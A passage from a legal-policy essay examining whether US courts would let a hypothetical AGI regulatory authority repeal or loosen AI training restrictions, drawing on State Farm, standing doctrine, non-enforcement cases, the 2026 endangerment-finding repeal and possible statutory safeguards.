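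The general objection to all these provisions is that an authority that has to prove less can more easily be wrong or vindictive. In the Anthropic litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had used a national security label to punish a company for criticizing it. Much of the evidence was that the government's stated reasons did not fit the label. Since *Slaughter*, the president could probably replace an AGI authority's leaders at will. If those leaders could refuse a license because a developer had not proved safety, they might never have to give a reason that a judge could recognize as a pretext. The developer could still sue for retaliation under the First Amendment, but it would have less evidence.

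## Would courts let an authority loosen its restrictions?

An AGI authority might also want to drop a limit on training, perhaps because new leaders think the danger is smaller. Courts apply the same test to repealing a safety rule as to adopting one. But repeal is often easier in practice, because the people a rule protects have trouble getting into court, and because an authority can loosen a restriction in ways that courts barely review.

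### The repeal of the airbag rule

The modern arbitrary-and-capricious test comes from a case about a repeal, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1967 the Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department turned to "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant, such as airbags and automatic seatbelts attached to the door. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car safety agency, estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

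In about 60 official notices, the department imposed the requirement, amended it, withdrew it and imposed it again. One version let manufacturers install a device that kept a car from starting until the belts were fastened. Drivers disliked the device so much that Congress banned such requirements. The 1977 version required passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year and let each manufacturer choose between airbags and automatic belts.

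In 1981, after a change of administration and with the car industry in trouble, NHTSA repealed the requirement. It had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. People could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant increase in belt use, and that about $1 billion was too much to spend on such an uncertain benefit. The insurer State Farm and an association of insurers sued.

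The manufacturers argued that courts should treat a repeal like a refusal to adopt a rule, which they review much more leniently. The Court disagreed, because an agency that repeals a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment. Justice Byron White wrote that any presumption would be "against changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record". He acknowledged that a repeal may be easier to justify, since it may not impose the costs of a new standard.

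All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by repealing the rule without discussing an airbag requirement, the obvious response if people would detach the belts. The Court did not require agencies to study every conceivable alternative, but the existing rule already provided for airbags, and NHTSA still believed that they worked. NHTSA therefore had to explain why it abandoned the whole rule instead of keeping the part that worked, much as EPA had to explain why nothing milder than its asbestos ban would do.

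The justices split 5–4 over the detachable belts. To justify its cost, the rule had to raise belt use by 13 percentage points, and NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even 5. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, but many of those cars would not start with the belts unfastened, and their buyers were not typical. The majority let NHTSA discount the surveys but objected that the agency had ignored the difference between automatic and ordinary belts. Someone who reattaches an automatic belt will keep using it without further effort, so inertia works in favor of belt use.

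An agency may therefore repeal a rule because of serious uncertainty about its benefits, but it may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". It must explain the evidence it has and, in general, why it is repealing the rule without first looking for more evidence. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought NHTSA's explanation was adequate. He added that a change of administration is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising a rule's costs and benefits.

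The insurers won their case, and the government eventually required passive restraints, phasing them in over four years from September 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The phase-in began 11 years after the August 1975 deadline in an earlier version of the rule.

### New leaders and old findings

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court made it somewhat easier for agencies to defend changes of policy. An appeals court had demanded a fuller explanation from the FCC because it was abandoning its more lenient policy on expletives. The Supreme Court found no basis for that demand in the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency must normally acknowledge that it is changing course, have good reasons for the new policy and believe that it is better. It does not have to persuade a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. But it may have to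 give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have relied on the old policy.

The Court has since enforced these limits against a repeal. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), five justices rejected the first Trump administration's attempt to end a program that protected people brought to the country illegally as children. Relying on *State Farm*, Chief Justice Roberts found that the department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, and had ignored how much people had come to rely on the program.

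Under these cases, new leaders of an AGI authority could not repeal a training limit just by noting that experts disagree. They would have to address the evidence their predecessors had cited and explain why they would not keep audits or staged approval. A more thorough original record would give them more evidence to address.

The new leaders could probably still repeal the limit if they did this work. If the old leaders gave more weight to worried scientists, the new ones could give more weight to skeptical ones, and under *Fox* they would not have to prove that the skeptics are right. When respectable experts disagree, courts defer to a choice to loosen a rule as well as to a precautionary one, as EPA's reversals on mercury suggest. Repeal would be harder if the statute required the authority to restrict any system that poses a significant risk, because the new leaders would then have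 to find that the risk was not significant. Even the skeptics' forecast comes close to the one-in-a-thousand risk in the Benzene case.

### Proving an injury that has not happened

A developer that opposes a restriction can show what the restriction costs it, but someone who opposes a repeal can usually show only an increased risk of harm. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal rules, has been inconsistent about whether an increased risk is enough for standing to sue.

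The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A treaty had phased it out but allowed exemptions for critical uses, and the environmental group thought EPA's exemptions were too generous. The extra pesticide would let more ultraviolet light through and cause some skin cancers. An expert for the pesticide industry estimated a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and EPA's expert estimated it at 1 in 129,000. The court first dismissed the case because the yearly risk was trivial, but changed its mind after EPA's expert explained that a lifetime figure was more appropriate. Since the group had nearly half a million members, the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer as a result. The group therefore had standing,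 but it lost because the treaty decisions it relied on were not enforceable in court.

A year later, another D.C. Circuit panel was much less welcoming in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, argued that NHTSA's rule on tire pressure warnings was too weak. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that standing is harder to establish when the plaintiff complains that an agency has regulated someone else too little. Almost any government decision slightly changes somebody's risk, so if that were enough, "virtually any citizen" could sue over virtually any decision. Judges would then end up supervising policy that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Kavanaugh required the group to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that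 increase is included, and he said the court must interpret "substantial" very strictly.

Public Citizen returned with a statistician, who estimated that one weakness in the rule raised each member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000, or two to 17 times the cancer risk that had been enough in 2006. In its second *Public Citizen* decision (2008), the D.C. Circuit called the calculation unreliable and dismissed the case. The statistician had included recalled tires, which often fail for reasons unrelated to pressure. He had also counted the cars in which the group's preferred standard would sound the warning earlier, but not the 39 percent in which it would sound later. The criticisms were fair, but the group had to win a dispute between statisticians before the court would consider whether the rule was lawful. Sturkie and Logan (2011) compared four of the court's decisions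 from this period and found that its approach to increased risk varied with the nature of the case.

The Supreme Court has also been strict about standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decision to relax its conditions on an abortion drug that they did not prescribe. The justices unanimously held that the doctors lacked standing. Kavanaugh, writing for the Court, acknowledged that perhaps nobody else would have standing either, in which case the dispute belonged to the political process.

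### A lawsuit about the end of the world

The closest precedent for a lawsuit over a kind of catastrophe that has never happened is a case about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it opened in 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop it because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that the US government, which had contributed $531 million, should first have studied the environmental effects. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) explains that the district court dismissed the case partly because the American contribution was less than 10 percent of the cost.

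On appeal in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit gave three reasons why the remaining plaintiff lacked standing. He had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm", not a credible threat. The United States did not control the collider, so it would not be responsible for the destruction of the Earth. And an order against the US government would not stop the European organization that ran the collider. The ruling is unpublished and not binding precedent. It seems right on its facts, because physicists had good grounds for dismissing the danger and no American court could stop the collider.

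An opponent of repealing an AGI restriction would have a stronger case on all three points. Many AI researchers take the danger seriously, the authority would have controlled the restriction, and a court could bring it back. But developers abroad could still cause the catastrophe, so the authority would argue that reinstating the rule would not make the plaintiff safe.

Taken at face value, the forecasts imply a much larger risk than the one in the ozone case. For slow AI progress, the expert forecasts imply that each person has about a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2050. If the restriction would have removed a fifth of that risk, repealing it adds

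1/1,000 × 1/5 = 1 in 5,000

to each person's risk, 40 times the industry's figure for skin cancer. An organization with 130,000 members would lose 26 of them on average.

The average does not show how the harm is spread among members. In the ozone case, with half a million members each facing an independent 1 in 200,000 risk, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one develops skin cancer. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would harm thousands of members at once, but on the same forecasts the chance that repeal causes one is 1 in 500, so most probably no member is harmed. A judge who requires a substantial probability of harm might well find 1 in 500 too low, although the expected number of deaths is far greater than in the ozone case. The judge might also dismiss the forecasts as unreliable, as the D.C. Circuit dismissed Public Citizen's statistics. The claim should not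 fail merely because everyone shares the danger, since Kavanaugh accepted that many people can each suffer a personal injury from the same cause.

### Better plaintiffs

States have a better chance of being allowed to sue. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state was losing coastline it owned to rising seas, and five justices held that states deserve "special solicitude" when they seek to protect such interests. EPA argued that American cars produced only a small share of the world's emissions, but the majority held that it was enough for a remedy to slow the harm. That reasoning would help a state answer the argument that AI developers abroad would carry on regardless.

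A state's own spending can also count as an injury. In 2017 EPA postponed for 20 months a rule meant to prevent explosions and toxic leaks at chemical plants. In *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018), the D.C. Circuit let states challenge the delay because they pay for the emergency response when a plant explodes, and it struck the delay down. A state that had spent money responding to attacks by AI agents could make a similar argument.

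Companies might sue too. The challengers in *State Farm* were insurers, which pay for car crashes, and an insurer that covers cyberattacks would have a comparable interest in AI restrictions. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emission rules for car manufacturers because the rules would reduce fuel sales. By the same reasoning, a company that audits AI systems could challenge the repeal of an audit requirement because it would lose customers, although a court might ask whether Congress wrote the law to protect auditors.

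### Loosening without a repeal

An authority that expects a lawsuit over a repeal could leave the rule in place and stop enforcing it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row challenged the FDA's refusal to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review a decision not to enforce, because an agency has to choose how to use its staff and money. Courts can review such a decision if the statute tells the agency when to enforce, and perhaps if the agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court refused to let states sue to demand more immigration arrests, so even a state may be unable to challenge a failure to enforce.

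A failure to write rules is nearly as hard to challenge. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists sued the federal government for failing to keep off-road vehicles out of possible wilderness areas. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a court can compel only a specific action that the law requires. A court could probably enforce a duty to issue AI testing rules by a certain date, but it could not enforce a general duty to keep AI safe. Even an apparently specific duty can take decades to litigate. *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* (Dreid, 2026) describes a pending claim that EPA has refused for 25 years to set standards for some kinds of incinerators covered by the Clean Air Act.

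Someone can also petition an agency to issue a rule and sue if it refuses. Courts review refusals very deferentially, but *Massachusetts* shows that such a suit can succeed. EPA had cited uncertainty about climate change, among other reasons, for refusing. The Court held that EPA could not refuse on that ground unless the uncertainty was so deep that it could not judge whether the emissions were dangerous, in which case EPA had to say so. An AGI authority might be able to say honestly that its own uncertainty is that deep.

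Courts can usually review waivers and generous licenses, but outsiders may be unable to challenge them. In a 2024 case summarized by Justia, the Ninth Circuit let three groups challenge a nuclear regulator's decision to exempt a power plant from a licensing requirement. People who live near a reactor can point to an obvious personal danger, but AI systems have no equivalent group of nearby residents. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court refused to consider objections to a license for storing nuclear waste because Texas and a landowners' group had not been admitted as parties to the licensing proceeding. If an AI statute used the same wording as the statute in that case, an authority could protect a lenient license from challenge by refusing to admit critics as parties.

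Some decisions fall outside the APA. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips to most countries and controlled the export of some powerful models' weights. On May 13, two days before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The APA's provisions on judicial review do not apply to export controls, so someone who thought the withdrawal dangerous had no ordinary way to demand the explanation that *State Farm* requires. The same exemption had protected the rule itself from APA challenges by chip companies.

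| How the authority loosens a restriction | Can a court review it? | Main obstacle for a challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Repeals or postpones the rule | Yes, by the ordinary test | Standing |
| Grants waivers or easy licenses | Usually | Standing, and sometimes admission to the proceeding |
| Refuses a petition for stricter rules | Yes, but very deferentially | The authority can cite other priorities |
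| Never writes the rules | Only if the law requires a specific action | Vague duties |
| Stops enforcing | Usually not | The presumption in *Heckler* |
| Withdraws an export control | Not under the APA | The statutory exemption |

### The repeals of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal rules that were unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Michigan* and *Ohio*. The White House told agencies to look for rules whose benefits did not justify their costs or whose basic assumptions no longer held. Both decisions thus became arguments for repealing rules that nobody had recently challenged in court.

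The memorandum also told agencies to skip public comment when they had "good cause". Doing so is risky, because it is hard to argue that comment is impracticable or unnecessary when the rule has been in force for years and its legality is disputed. EPA took comments before its two most prominent repeals of 2026, which removed its stricter mercury limits and its finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous.

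EPA made the endangerment finding in 2009, after losing *Massachusetts*, and repealed it on February 12, 2026, together with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the agency mainly argued that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles in response to global climate change. It cited the major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright*. This let EPA base the repeal on a reading of the law instead of proving that greenhouse gases are harmless.

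A legal argument of this kind could prevent later administrations from reversing a repeal. If EPA had said only that the evidence was too weak, a later administration could weigh it again. But if the Supreme Court agrees that EPA has no such power, only Congress could restore it, according to experts interviewed for *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate pollution* (Nilsen, 2026). An AGI authority that wanted to stop its successors from reinstating restrictions could likewise claim that Congress never gave it the power to restrict training. A statute that expressly grants that power would prevent this argument.

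EPA may well lose. In *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy post, a lawyer who once made EPA's main argument in a brief for a libertarian institute calls the agency's case weak. He points out that the Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Massachusetts*, and that its decision in *Loper Bright* expressly left earlier interpretations of statutes in place. But all five justices in the *Massachusetts* majority have left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain. Jody Freeman of Harvard Law School told Nilsen that the administration thinks it might find five votes.

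EPA also suggested that cutting emissions from American vehicles would be futile. Health and environmental groups disputed this in an April petition asking EPA to reconsider. EPA's claim resembles the argument that restricting AGI in the United States achieves nothing if other countries develop it, although, unlike with climate change, whether an AI catastrophe happens might depend on a single developer.

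The litigation has moved slowly. Seventeen groups sued in the D.C. Circuit on February 18, and a coalition that included 24 states followed a month later. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, reports that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main briefs. It had not scheduled those briefs by mid-August, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Both authors support the repeal and accuse the court of stalling until a new president can reverse it. But delay also helps EPA, because the repeal is in force. On October 5 the court refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend it, as Lotshaw (2026) reports in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*. The same court had also refused to suspend EPA's smog plan before the Supreme Court suspended it, so the October refusal is not clear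 evidence that the court prefers deregulation.

In January, EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on some health benefits of cleaner air. This also makes repeals look better in cost-benefit analyses, because the savings to companies are still counted in dollars. No court appears to have ruled on the practice. A challenger could argue that EPA's earlier valuations were findings, and that *Fox* requires the agency to explain why it abandoned them. That argument would be weaker against an authority repealing an AGI restriction, because nobody had a reliable dollar value for the danger.

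### Whether review is one-sided

Critics of judicial review argue that it works against safety, because companies can challenge strict rules much more easily than the public can challenge weak ones. Standing requirements and the limits on reviewing inaction support this argument. So does the Fifth Circuit's November ruling on asbestos, although the trade associations in that case also failed to prove standing. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by 22 young people against three presidential orders promoting fossil fuels, according to ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026). The district court had found that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that it could not remedy their injuries.

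But courts have struck down plenty of deregulation when a challenger had standing. In 2003, the Second Circuit vacated an earlier version of the tire warning rule for being too weak, in a case Public Citizen helped bring. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked roughly 250 challenges to the first Trump administration's agency actions, many of them deregulatory, and found that the agencies won only about a fifth of the time. By a common estimate, agencies usually win about 70 percent of their cases.

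The comparison exaggerates how strict courts are about repeals. The tracker counted an agency as unsuccessful if it withdrew an action after being sued, and the cases covered immigration and other subjects besides safety. Agencies also lost many cases because they rushed, for example by postponing rules without public comment. An agency that learned from those losses would do better in court with the same policies.

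It is too early to give a comparable figure for repeals since 2025 because the most important cases are undecided, and the early signs are mixed. *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that a lower court blocked EPA's attempt to let Congress cancel permissions for California's own vehicle standards, and that the government has asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse that ruling. In October, D.C. Circuit judges seemed doubtful about EPA's decision to give oil and gas companies more time to control methane, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*. The administration did better in the Supreme Court, which granted most of its emergency requests in 2025, but few of those requests concerned safety rules.

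The bias therefore seems to come more from the rules on who can sue than from how judges treat the cases they hear. Suppose only a quarter of repeals have a challenger with standing, and challengers win 80 percent of the cases that courts agree to decide. Courts would then overturn only 20 percent of repeals. For AGI, the share of repeals that anyone has standing to challenge could be especially low, because the feared catastrophe has no past victims.

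### Protection that Congress could write into the statute

Even if Congress let citizens sue the authority for failing to do something the law requires, as it did in the Clean Air Act, they would still need standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give everyone a right to sue merely because an agency is breaking the law. Kavanaugh suggested in *Public Citizen* that Congress could instead let injured people sue the companies responsible. That works for car accidents, but it would help little with a catastrophe that might leave no plaintiffs and no company able to pay damages.

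A right to information is more promising. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they had been denied information they said the law required a political group to disclose. If an AI statute entitled the public to see the results of safety tests, people who had a real use for the results could sue when the authority withheld them, without having to prove that a catastrophe was likely. But such a lawsuit might win only the information and leave the repeal in force.

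Congress could also forbid the authority to weaken a restriction. Federal law already forbids weakening energy efficiency standards for household appliances. In 2001 the Department of Energy adopted a strict standard for air conditioners, then tried to replace it with a weaker one after a change of administration. The Second Circuit blocked the change in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). The court had to decide only whether the second standard was weaker than the first, not which was better.

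An absolute bar on loosening restrictions would suit AGI badly. A less efficient refrigerator has no benefit in itself, but a looser limit on AI training might, because the original limit could turn out to be pointless or even harmful, for example if it drove development to less careful countries. A cautious authority might also set a limit too loosely at the start if it knew it could never relax it. Congress could instead let the authority loosen a limit only after finding, on the evidence, that the change would not significantly increase the risk of mass deaths. The authority would then bear the burden of uncertainty when it loosens a rule. But if nobody can measure the risk, it might never be able to make the finding, and the restriction would become permanent by default.

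A milder alternative is to require the authority to review the restriction every two years and publish a decision, with reasons, to tighten, keep or relax it. A court could enforce the deadline under *Norton* because publishing a decision is a specific act, although someone with standing would still have to sue. Congress could also delay any repeal for perhaps six months after publication and tell courts to hear challenges quickly. Otherwise a developer could finish training a previously forbidden system while the lawsuit was pending. If the restriction was useless, the delay would deprive everyone of the new system's benefits for those six months.
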